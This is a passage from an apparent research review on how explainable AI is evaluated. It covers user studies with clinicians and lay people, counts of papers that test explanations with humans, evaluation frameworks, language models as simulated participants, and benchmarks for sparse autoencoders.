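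However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its diagnostic accuracy from 75 to 80 per cent, so the radiologists with explanations had better advice to follow. Their advantage remained significant when the analysis adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It was not significant when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every group or wrong in every group, though this left fewer cases and excluded some where advice could have made the most difference.

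They suggest that explanations helped the radiologists spot GPT-4's errors, but their figures offer little support for this. The radiologists followed about 30 per cent of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw its reasoning, compared with 25 to 31 per cent when they saw little or none.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to identify skin diseases and randomly assigned 153 primary care physicians to see its prediction alone or with a heatmap, similar images or an explanation from a language model. The physicians listed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Without help, their first choice was right 11.5 per cent of the time. The AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average, and physicians who saw the prediction alone improved most. Those who saw the language model's explanations improved least, according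 to Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

Experience may also matter within a profession. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), clinicians chose insulin doses with the help of a system that explained its recommendations. Junior clinicians became significantly more accurate with it, while senior clinicians' accuracy barely changed, but both groups became more confident. However, Chanda and colleagues found no link between dermatologists' years of experience and how much they gained from explanations.

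Xu and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment with 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The ranking was reversed. Accuracy rose by 7.7 points with the language model's explanations and by 4.8 with the prediction alone.

| Change in lay people's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
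| With language model's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The language model's explanations made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. This helped overall because the AI was right in ten of every twelve cases. If the effects in the table stayed the same, the explanations would lose their advantage over the prediction alone once the AI was right less than about 58 per cent of the time.

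A researcher who had tested only lay people would have recommended the language model's explanations, which helped the physicians least. But the physicians also had a much harder task, with many possible diseases instead of two, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the users or the task changed the ranking.

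## How often published papers test explanations with people

Few papers on explanations include any test with people. Several groups have measured the share, and their results range from under 1 per cent to about a third.

### Why one count found 0.7 per cent and another 22

The lowest figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a large database of academic papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of these and judged that 128 included a test with people, 109 did not and 16 were off topic. The 128 papers are 0.7 per cent of the 18,254.

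Nauta and colleagues got a much higher figure, finding a user study in 22 per cent of their 312 conference papers from 2014 to 2020. All the papers introduced an explanation method, and the team read the main text of each. A further 33 per cent offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few explanations that looked reasonable and that the researchers may have picked for that reason. The share relying on such examples fell over the period, but the share with a user study stayed at around 20 per cent.

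The two groups looked for tests in different places. Suh and colleagues did not open the other 18,001 papers, so they counted a paper as untested if it described its user study only in the body. Their search terms were also narrow. An abstract had to contain a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before a form of "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluate", "validate", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned "a user study" but none of the phrases they searched for.

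They also counted different kinds of papers. The Scopus search included any paper with "explainable AI" or a similar phrase in its title or abstract, and presumably many of these apply an existing method such as SHAP to a new dataset. Someone using SHAP to study crop yields has less reason to test it on people than someone inventing a new method.

Suh and colleagues found 128 papers in the Scopus set that tested explanations with people. If the true rate were 20 per cent, there would be about 3,650 such papers, and their search would have missed roughly 27 of every 28. They argue that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, the rate would only be 7 per cent, but their data do not rule out a larger error. Reading a random sample of the unopened papers would help to settle this. If the true rate is 20 per cent, a sample of 200 should contain about 40 tests with people.

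The 0.7 per cent is therefore a minimum. It is evidence that very few papers mention a test with people in their title or abstract, but not that fewer than 1 per cent carry one out, as the paper's title claims. Nauta and colleagues found that about one in five papers introducing a method at leading AI conferences tested it with people. This figure may be slightly low, because they didn't read appendices, and it can't be extended to the thousands of papers published elsewhere.

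### Newer and smaller counts

The most recent count, by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about 617 papers from three large machine-learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Only 11 per cent of the papers claimed to include a user study, while 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them. That is a small check for 20 different questions, but the share of papers claiming a user study varied little between conferences, from 9 to 11 per cent.

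The difference between 22 and 11 per cent doesn't show that tests with people have become rarer, because Nauta and colleagues also included conferences on computer vision, language and web search. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their procedure to a vision conference and a language conference from 2025, they found user studies in 19 and 20 per cent of papers, though the samples were much smaller. They also counted papers that only analyse existing methods, which Nauta and colleagues left out of their figure.

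In one of two older counts that are often cited, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017, *Explainable AI*) reviewed the reading list for a workshop on explainable AI. Of the 14 relevant papers that presented something to test, four, including Ribeiro and colleagues' paper on LIME, used data from experiments with people. Suh and colleagues mistakenly report this result as none out of 23.

Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 25 papers on explaining programs that learn by trial and error from rewards, and found that 17 had no test with users. In one of the 17, Verma and colleagues described their program's strategy as "human readable source code" but did not test how well people could understand it.

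| Papers | How researchers looked for a test | Tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| 18,254 on explainable AI | Searched titles and abstracts, then scored 253 papers | 0.7% |
| 312 introducing a method, 2014–2020 | Read the main text | 22% |
| 617 from three machine-learning conferences | Had a language model answer questions | 11% |
| 14 from a workshop reading list | Read the papers | 29% |
| 25 on reinforcement learning | Read the papers | 32% |

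The last two percentages are very rough. Even if the 14 workshop papers had been a random sample, finding four would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 8 to 58 per cent. But in all five counts, most papers didn't test their explanations with people.

### How many used the intended users on a real task?

There is no general count of application-grounded tests. The closest figure is from Nauta and colleagues, who report that 23 per cent of the user studies in their set involved domain experts. This amounts to roughly 16 papers, or about 5 per cent of all 312.

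Nauta and colleagues label studies with experts application-grounded, but experts can also do simplified tasks. For instance, a radiologist who rates heatmaps for plausibility is not making a diagnosis. Counting experts would also miss realistic tests of systems meant for lay people, such as students who need homework hints. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 5 per cent.

Suh and colleagues don't report how many of their 128 studies used experts, but they noticed that many recruited college students, even for tools meant for doctors, pilots or security specialists. Some had only two or three experts, and 13 didn't report how many people took part. Many also didn't report the participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers, who may have recruited colleagues with a reason to give favorable answers. Some studies only asked people whether they found the output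 explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors.

The reinforcement-learning papers were even further from real use, with 16 of the 25 involving video games. Among the studies with participants, one had three experts, one had 31 students, another had 40 students, and three recruited online workers.

Medicine has the most detailed reviews, perhaps because the intended users are easy to identify:

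- Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, examined 31 tests with people of explanations in systems that support clinical decisions. The typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians.
- *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* covers 61 studies. Clinicians or other experts reviewed the explanations in 28 of them, and 16 included a reader study, in which clinicians assess cases or a model's outputs.
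- *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, on detecting cognitive decline from speech, found only three user studies, two of them with medical professionals.
- *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* cites a review of 69 cancer studies by Mohamed and colleagues, which found that 83 per cent excluded clinicians.

The dental figures are higher than the 5 per cent from AI conferences, but they use a looser standard for what counts as a test. A clinician can review an explanation without using it to treat anyone, and a reader study may test the model's output more than its explanation. Gambetti and colleagues' review included only studies that had a test with people, so it shows how large such tests usually are but not how common they are.

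Small groups of experts are also normal outside AI. Rong and colleagues cite a review by Gegenfurtner and colleagues of 73 sources, in which most studies had only five to ten experts. The group of three fraud analysts was only slightly smaller than that.

For language models, there are only general statements, without percentages, about how often researchers test explanations with people. Madsen and colleagues wrote that application-grounded tests are rare, and *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that researchers introduce many methods without any human evaluation. There seems to be no count for mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 19 per cent of the papers they examined were mainly about this subject, but they don't report how many of those had a user study.

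### Why these tests are rare

The usual explanation for why machine-learning researchers avoid user studies, and the one Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest, is that they take more time and money than computed tests. This is convincing for studies that need experts. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of explanations for cardiovascular healthcare professionals, reports that researchers often settle for lay participants or oversimplified tasks because of the resources needed to test with experts.

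Cost is a weaker explanation for having no participants at all. Nofshin and colleagues paid $3.60 per person, and at that rate 100 lay participants would cost $360. The researchers' own time is probably a bigger obstacle. Someone who has never run such an experiment may need months to learn how, while computing a score may take only a few lines of code.

Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, where researchers face similar difficulties getting ethics approval and finding participants. Those difficulties therefore can't be the whole explanation either. The difference probably has more to do with training and with what reviewers expect. All the papers in Nauta and colleagues' set had passed review at selective conferences, though nearly four in five had no user study, so reviewers were willing to accept papers without one.

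Publishing incentives also favour new methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 77 per cent of the papers they counted proposed one. They want reviewers to treat a well-designed evaluation as a contribution in its own right, and Suh and colleagues want reviewers to object when a paper claims explainability with little or no evidence. Neither group studied reviewers' decisions, so it is uncertain how much either change would help.

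Some researchers think their explanations don't need testing. In the 109 papers without a test, Suh and colleagues found that some researchers called their method explainable by design, and others thought it was enough to have trained it on data from people. Many treated plain language or brevity as proof that people would understand. This assumption is risky. Suh and colleagues cite work by Siu and colleagues in which even experts were far too confident that they understood explanations they had helped to create.

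The most respectable reason for not testing a method with people is that it may not be ready. Miller and colleagues and Doshi-Velez and Kim all accept computed tests for methods in early development. But if researchers were only postponing tests with people, many later papers should report those tests. Nauta and colleagues found 361 papers that introduced, applied or evaluated explanation methods, and only 49 didn't introduce a new one. The number of such papers rose in 2019 and 2020, and some follow-up tests may have appeared at other conferences or in journals. Still, researchers at these twelve conferences were much more likely to propose a new method than to return to an old one.

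Mechanistic interpretability may also have few outside users to recruit. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a review of hundreds of papers on interpreting language models, found that explanations of a model's internal components are popular among language researchers but rarely used in other fields. The intended users are then mostly other researchers, who are experts with little time to spare.

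### Does every paper need a user study?

Few of the critics think every paper should include an experiment with people. Miller and colleagues explicitly reject the idea and consider computational problems worth studying for their own sake. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods that are supposed to be useful to someone, but exempt research on models' internals that aims at scientific understanding. Suh and colleagues make a similar exception for papers that use explanations to discover something about the world, because specialists can check the discovery directly. They believe such papers are a small minority, but didn't count them.

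Suh and colleagues nevertheless regard tests with people as the gold standard for claims of explainability. They compare an untested explanation to a drug that a company sells without clinical trials, however sure it is that the drug works. The comparison is fair for a hospital about to give its doctors an explanation tool, but less fair as a criticism of individual papers, since chemists publish many papers about compounds that nobody has yet tried on a patient. Without a trial, those chemists can't claim that a compound cures anyone, and Doshi-Velez and Kim apply the same rule to explanations.

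A common objection to user studies is that participants are biased and hard to sample properly. Suh and colleagues reply that datasets for measuring accuracy, such as collections of labelled photographs or film reviews, have the same problems, and researchers still use them. This is a good argument against ruling out user studies altogether, but it doesn't help a researcher decide whether a particular paper needs one.

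The number that matters is the share of papers that claim to help people but don't test the claim, and none of the counts measures it well. Suh and colleagues come closest. They found that 109 of 237 relevant papers (46 per cent) used the language of human testing in the title or abstract but didn't test their explanations with people. However, their search terms included "user feedback", which could describe a feature of the system, and an abstract can mention human evaluation only to recommend it for later. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 76 per cent of papers claimed to demonstrate a practical benefit, while only 11 per cent included a user study. But their definition of a benefit included improving a model's performance, which researchers can measure without a user study.

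## Where the three levels blur, and later schemes that redraw them

An expert who only rates explanations is hard to classify because each of the three levels combines who takes part with how realistic the task is. Researchers can vary these separately, which gives seven combinations. The three original levels are in bold.

| | Real task, or part of it | Simplified task | Formula only |
|---|---|---|---|
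| Intended users | Doctors diagnose patients (**application-grounded**) | Doctors rate explanations | |
| Other people | Online workers look for melanomas | Online workers predict a model's output (**human-grounded**) | |
| Software | An algorithm decides which orders are fraudulent | A language model predicts another model's output | A program counts features (**functionally-grounded**) |

### Four hard cases

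Doshi-Velez and Kim explicitly count an evaluation as application-grounded when experts do a "simpler or partial" version of the real task. However, they also describe human-grounded tests as simpler experiments that keep the essence of the application, so simplicity can't separate the two levels. A more workable rule is whether the participant's answer would be useful in the real job. By this rule, a radiologist who diagnoses 20 scans instead of a full day's worth is still doing an application-grounded task, but one who guesses a model's output is not, because the guess is no use to a patient.

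Tests with lay people also count as application-grounded when those people are the intended users, as with the students given homework hints. Later writers often overlook this. Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe application-grounded tests as tests on human experts and human-grounded tests as tests on an arbitrary person in a general setting, so the students fit neither description.

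Doshi-Velez and Kim don't say how to classify a study in which experts only rate explanations. They list choosing the better of two explanations as a human-grounded task, which suggests that this kind of study is human-grounded too. Nauta and colleagues' rule would make it application-grounded because the participants are experts. Classifying by task works better here, since the fraud analysts' expertise didn't make their ratings a good measure of usefulness.

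The 2017 paper doesn't discuss software that does a realistic task either. Jesus and colleagues put simulations of human behaviour on tasks such as fraud detection in the functionally-grounded group, since no people take part. But Doshi-Velez and Kim reserve that group for evaluations that use a formal definition of interpretability. The share of frauds an algorithm catches is the score the retailer would use for its analysts, not a definition of interpretability.

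### Sorting tests by stage

Speith and Langer propose a different classification, which groups tests by the stage of the explanation process they measure. A method is supposed to provide information that helps someone understand the system, and that understanding is supposed to help achieve desiderata, the outcomes people want, such as better decisions or justified trust.

| Stage | Example without people | Example with people |
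|---|---|---|
| Information | Faithfulness score | Satisfaction scale |
| Understanding | Size of the model | Predicting the model's output |
| Desiderata | None found | Finding bugs, working faster |

This helps most when an explanation fails. If doctors do no better with it, the explanation may be wrong, the doctors may have misread it, or they may have understood it but learned nothing they could use. A test at each stage could show which of these happened. It could also expose a false success, since an explanation may raise trust just by making an output look justified.

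Some of the placements are doubtful. Model size is classed under understanding, although measuring it doesn't test whether anyone understands the model, and Speith and Langer admit that some large models are easier to follow than smaller ones. They also note that Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale partly measures how well people feel they understand, so it covers two stages.

### Naming the use case first

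Testing whether an explanation achieves what people want requires stating precisely what they want. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving from Mythos to Diagnostics* that goals such as "debugging" and "trust" are too broad. They compare explanation methods to medical instruments. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone and a heart monitor can reveal an irregular rhythm, but neither gives a doctor a general understanding of the patient's health.

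They recommend that researchers first agree on a specific use case with the people who will use the method, then choose candidate methods, and finally test whether those methods help. For example, a data scientist wants to debug a model that detects objects in photographs. She and the researchers narrow this down to finding cases where the model relies on one object to detect another. This use case is much more specific than the contexts of use that Liao and colleagues asked about, such as auditing.

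Proxy metrics still have a limited role. Someone who designs a feature attribution method has to define importance and choose a baseline input for comparison, such as an all-black image. A proxy metric can then measure how well the method meets that technical goal, but showing that the method finds the data scientist's bug requires a separate test.

### Training an algorithm to do the user's task

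Three of the same researchers later helped to develop a cheap way of running such a test. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, train an algorithm to do the user's task from the information a participant would see. Their method, SimEvals, has three steps:

1. **Generate examples.** Each example combines what a participant would see, such as a record and its explanation, with the correct answer to the task.
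2. **Train the algorithm.** The researchers train a separate one for each explanation method. This corresponds to the practice questions that people get at the start of an experiment.
3. **Test it on new examples.** Higher accuracy suggests that the explanation contains more of the information needed for the task.

Chen and colleagues compared the algorithms with people on three tasks. They used Hase and Bansal's human results for the task of predicting outputs and ran new experiments for the other two, with 20 online workers per condition. In one, workers judged whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature increased. In the other, workers judged whether someone had filled in missing ages in the training data with the average age. GAM, one of the methods tested, is a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature.

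| Task | Information shown | Algorithm correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Judge the effect of a change | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect the data fault | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
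| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The large gaps between methods in the algorithm's results also appeared in people's results. LIME was far ahead for judging changes but far behind SHAP and GAM for detecting the data fault, so a single ranking of the methods would have been misleading. However, the algorithm's accuracy was a poor estimate of people's accuracy, and small differences between methods did not carry over. For example, SHAP came second for the algorithm on the second task but last for people.

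That reversal may be due to chance, since people's scores with SHAP, GAM and no explanation did not differ significantly. But it could also reflect a weakness of SHAP. A positive SHAP score doesn't mean that increasing the feature will raise the output. An algorithm trained on the correct answers can learn to ignore a misleading score, while a person may trust it.

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied SimEvals to the fraud task from Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment. In general, neither the simulation nor the experiment with analysts showed a significant difference among the three explanation methods. This agreement is weak support for SimEvals, because the experiment with analysts would probably have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

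Chen and colleagues present SimEvals as a way to choose which explanations to test on people, and Rong and colleagues agree that SimEvals can't replace those tests because it leaves out people's cognitive biases. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tried to simulate some human limitations. They asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output, then built simulated users that followed the students' strategies and gradually forgot earlier examples. Some students had looked only at which features were important and ignored the features' values, a poor strategy that a realistic simulation still needs to include. The simulated users matched people's decisions in a later experiment better than ordinary machine-learning models did.

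### Language models as participants

Researchers can also give a language model the instructions, explanations and questions that a human participant would receive. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) reported that language models reproduced most of the conclusions of one user study, though results varied between models.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, adapting five human studies for 14 language models. They mainly checked whether each model ranked the conditions in the same order as people had, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The correlation averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.31 for the worst model to 0.88 for the best.

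| Purpose of the explanation | Conditions ranked | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging people to watch a film | 6 | 0.76 |
| Teaching people to make predictions | 3 | 0.71 |
| Helping people decide when to rely on an AI | 3 | 0.67 |
| Helping people improve a model | 3 | 0.57 |
| Advising rejected loan applicants | None | 0.51 |

These figures are less precise than they look. With only three conditions, a model that ranked them at random would get a positive correlation with the human order half the time, because three of the six possible orders give one. Swapping two neighbouring conditions still gives a correlation of 0.5, even if the swap puts the wrong explanation first. The loan figure measures how consistently the language models were less willing to follow advice that required bigger changes. The original study had found this pattern in people, but the figure doesn't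 compare the models' rankings with theirs.

To explain when a ranking should carry over from a language model to people, Kenny and colleagues point out that two badly calibrated thermometers can still agree on which of two rooms is warmer. Suppose people score 64 per cent with explanation A and 60 with B, while a language model scores 90 and 85. The model's scores are 26 points too high for A and 25 for B. These errors differ by one point, less than the four-point gap between people's scores, so A still comes first. If the model scored 88 and 90 instead, the errors would differ by six points and B would come first.

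Language models are therefore most reliable when people's results differ widely. That limits their usefulness, because Haag's meta-analysis found only small average differences between types of explanation. In the model-improvement study, where the human averages were close, two of the newer models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus, had correlations of −0.5.

A language model can also be too good at the task. Kenny and colleagues left a second reliance study, on classifying biographies, out of their main results because the models were already very accurate without help. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined this problem in forward simulation. They chose test cases so that the classifier being explained was wrong half the time. A language model that always gave the true label would therefore match the classifier in 50 per cent of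 cases. On several datasets, language models that saw only the task and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, matched it more than 70 per cent of the time. They must therefore have made at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes.

Adding explanations usually made little difference to the predictions. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation associated dentists with teeth and dentistry, while another listed words such as "professor" and "scholarship" as evidence against the label. The language model's average score was the same with both explanations.

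Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" forces the language model to use the explanation, but an explanation can then score well just by naming the hidden class. Poché and colleagues showed that a fake explanation that did this scored higher than every real method of the kind they compared. They recommend including this fake explanation as a check and using more cases where the classifier is wrong. Their experiments used fairly small language models, and a stronger one could need the explanation even less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both people and language models predict another model's answers. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one, so an explanation's measured usefulness depends on which model stands in for the user.

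A language model can rank reliance rates much as people do and still make large errors in the rates themselves. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) compared models with people who saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. One model's reliance rates had a rank correlation of 0.87 with people's but were off by 31 percentage points on average. The most accurate model was off by 22.5 points, and its estimates of how reliance varied between subjects, such as law and mathematics, were worse than assuming no variation (an average error of 8.3 points against 4.6). These were older open models, and the study varied the AI's wording rather than explanations, so newer models might do better on interpretability tests.

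Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that small changes in wording could make language models and people respond differently. They recommend checking the models against people for every new application. This check removes much of the saving from using a model in place of people if a researcher wants to compare two explanations only once. Using a model makes more sense for someone who plans hundreds of similar comparisons and can check a sample of them with people.

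*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) points out that simulated participants' resemblance to people matters only for claims about people. If an explanation is meant for software, such as an agent that audits other models, a test on that software is a test on the intended user.

### Judging an explanation by what people do with it

Some explanations are useful even if their final users never see them. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge interpretability work by whether it leads to decisions that people would not otherwise have made and that serve a goal outside interpretability. It rates work on concreteness, which is how precisely the work specifies an action, and validation, which is how much evidence there is that the action works.

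For the wolf classifier, the suggestion that a heatmap could help with debugging is neither concrete nor validated. The suggestion to add photographs of huskies in snow to the training set is concrete, and it becomes validated when someone retrains the classifier and finds that it does better on varied photographs. No user needs to look at a heatmap during that test, so it doesn't fit the usual idea of an application-grounded evaluation, but its result matters to anyone who wants to recognise wolves.

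Orgad and colleagues also want comparisons with alternatives that require no understanding of the model's internals, such as changing a language model's instructions or training it further. In the wolf case, a researcher could add the same number of randomly chosen photographs. If that worked equally well, the heatmap would have contributed little. She should also check that the change didn't make the classifier worse at recognising other animals.

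Orgad and colleagues don't ask every paper to meet this standard immediately. They call exploratory work essential and give the example of Geva and colleagues, who described certain layers of a language model as a kind of memory that stores key-value pairs. Geva and colleagues recommended no action, but other researchers later used their description to develop methods for editing what a model has learned. Orgad and colleagues add that a successful application makes the original finding more credible, because an artefact of the analysis would be less likely to produce the expected effect.

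This defence is reasonable, but it does little to help reviewers judge a new exploratory paper. They could not have known in advance that the memory description would lead to useful editing methods. Concreteness and validation are easier to apply to papers that already claim a practical benefit.

### Four tests for mechanistic interpretability

Barez and colleagues recommend evaluating research on models' internals on five dimensions. Four are computed: whether importance scores match the real effects of a model's parts, how much of the behaviour those parts account for, how stable the findings are, and whether the parts actually cause the behaviour. The fifth is whether people can understand and use the result, for which they propose four tasks:

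- **Prediction.** People predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, with and without the explanation.
- **Identification.** People see a mistaken output and look for its cause, again with and without the explanation. Researchers record both accuracy and time.
- **Intervention.** People propose a fix based on the explanation, and researchers check whether it works.
- **Agreement.** Several people describe the same part of the model, for example by summarising the texts that activate a feature, and researchers measure how well the descriptions match.

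Raw agreement can be misleading for the last task. Suppose two people each decide whether 100 features respond to place names. Each says yes to ten features, but only five features get a yes from both, so they give the same answer for 90. Two people who each said yes to ten features at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a measure that Barez and colleagues suggest, corrects for this chance agreement and gives (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which is much less impressive than 90 per cent. Even perfect agreement would show only that the descriptions are reliable, not that they are accurate.

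The intervention task gives the most direct evidence of usefulness, especially if the participants are engineers who maintain such models. Barez and colleagues warn that results depend on the participants' expertise, because an explanation clear to interpretability researchers may mean nothing to a doctor.

### New distinctions and new names

Several later schemes mostly rename the original levels. Speith and Langer report that Bibal and Frénay divide tests into user-based and heuristic-based, while Vilone and Longo divide them into human-centred and objective. Both schemes separate tests with people from tests without them, but they group a doctor making a diagnosis with an online worker rating a heatmap. Kenny and colleagues' "purpose-grounded" approach is largely application-grounded evaluation with a list of five purposes, although it applies the same measures to people and language models.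 Barez and colleagues' prediction task is forward simulation, and Doshi-Velez and Kim had already suggested judging explanations by whether people identify errors better.

Speith and Langer's stages add a useful distinction, because a trust questionnaire and a prediction task can involve the same lay people and both count as human-grounded, yet measure different things. Chen, Li and colleagues add precision more than a new category, since Doshi-Velez and Kim already wanted the test to match the claim. SimEvals adds a test that Doshi-Velez and Kim didn't anticipate, which measures whether an explanation contains the information a task needs, separately from whether people can use it. Orgad and colleagues add the case where the explanation's benefit is a better model, which researchers can measure without asking anyone to read the explanation.

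## Downstream tasks for methods that examine a model's internals

At first, researchers judged sparse autoencoders by the two quantities that training already minimises: the number of active features and the decoder's error in reconstructing the original activations from them.

### Reconstruction against sparsity

Loss recovered is a common measure of reconstruction. Suppose a language model's prediction error, or loss, is normally 2.0. It rises to 10.0 if a researcher sets the activations at one layer to zero, but only to 2.4 if she replaces them with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The autoencoder has recovered (10.0 − 2.4) ÷ (10.0 − 2.0), or 95 per cent, of the loss. A new design counts as an improvement if it recovers more with the same number of active features.

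This is a proxy metric in the 2017 sense, since it involves no reader and no task. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which the metric fails. An autoencoder with unlimited features could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, but nobody would learn anything from it, because it would be like a dictionary with a different word for every possible sentence.

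A more ordinary failure is feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so activating both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature is redundant. An autoencoder can activate one fewer feature by learning "pig" and "mammals except pigs" instead. This improves its sparsity, but labeling the second feature "mammal" would be wrong because it doesn't activate on pigs.

### The main tests in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues put together eight measures, including loss recovered and a test for absorption, and applied them to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. Most of the other measures use concepts people have already labelled.

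Sparse probing tests whether an autoencoder has learned a separate feature for a known concept. To test for "nurse", a researcher runs biographies through the language model and finds the feature whose average activation differs most between biographies of nurses and those of other people. She then trains a simple classifier on that feature alone and tests it on new biographies. High accuracy means that the autoencoder has isolated the concept, even though it was trained without labels for it. She can also repeat the test with two or five features.

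In automated interpretation, a language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. A language model judge then uses the description to predict which of 14 other texts activate the feature. This is forward simulation with a language model as the participant. Ten of the 14 texts are random and will rarely activate the feature, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71 per cent of the time.

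Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier deliberately trained on biased data that contain only male professors and female nurses, so it can use gender to tell the professions apart. The researcher sets the features most closely associated with gender to zero, then tests the classifier on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves. If accuracy rises from 60 to 74 per cent, and a classifier trained on unbiased data gets 95 per cent, the score is 14 ÷ 35 = 0.40.

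Two tests measure disentanglement, which is how well an autoencoder keeps different concepts apart:

- In targeted probe perturbation, the researcher removes the features for one profession, such as accountants. This should harm a classifier for accountants but not one for dentists. If the accountant classifier loses 20 points of accuracy and the others lose 3 on average, the score is 0.17.
- In RAVEL, she replaces some of the feature values for Paris with those for Tokyo. Ideally, the language model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

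The results show that reconstruction is a poor guide to these other qualities. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, nested subsets of the features have to work as autoencoders on their own. This design reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading ones at the same sparsity, but with 40 to 200 active features, it generally did best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL and both tests that remove features. Increasing the number of available features from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction and automated interpretation, but made absorption worse for nearly every design.

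The Matryoshka design's advantage in removing spurious correlations did not appear on a much smaller language model. Autoencoders trained on a finished language model also scored only slightly higher on automated interpretation than those trained on a model with random parameters, which hasn't learned any concepts. A high score on that test is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

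### Chanin's audit of the tests

If the other tests are unsound, reconstruction scores that disagree with them are not evidence against reconstruction as a metric. Chanin (2026), one of the researchers behind SAEBench, checked six of these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*.

To check reliability, Chanin began the audit by running each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed, which controls choices such as which features a test samples. Any difference between the five scores was therefore noise.

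| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

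The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For targeted probe perturbation, 0.021 ÷ 0.094 is about 22 per cent, and Chanin's unrounded figures give 23 per cent. The last column gives the smallest difference between two autoencoders' scores, with one run each, that is unlikely to be noise. For targeted probe perturbation, this difference is nearly as large as the average score.

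The coefficient of variation is high partly because the mean score is close to zero. When Chanin removed 500 features instead of 50, the mean rose to 0.345 and the coefficient of variation fell to 2.8 per cent. The test is fairly repeatable at that setting but has a different problem.

Chanin trained four autoencoders with clearly different designs or sparsity and tested them repeatedly during training. Scores for reconstruction, sparse probing and automated interpretation improved. But scores for targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal fell in all four when the tests removed 50 or more features. Spurious correlation removal scores also fell in two of the four at the standard setting of ten features. Someone who relied on these two metrics would conclude that training was damaging the autoencoders.

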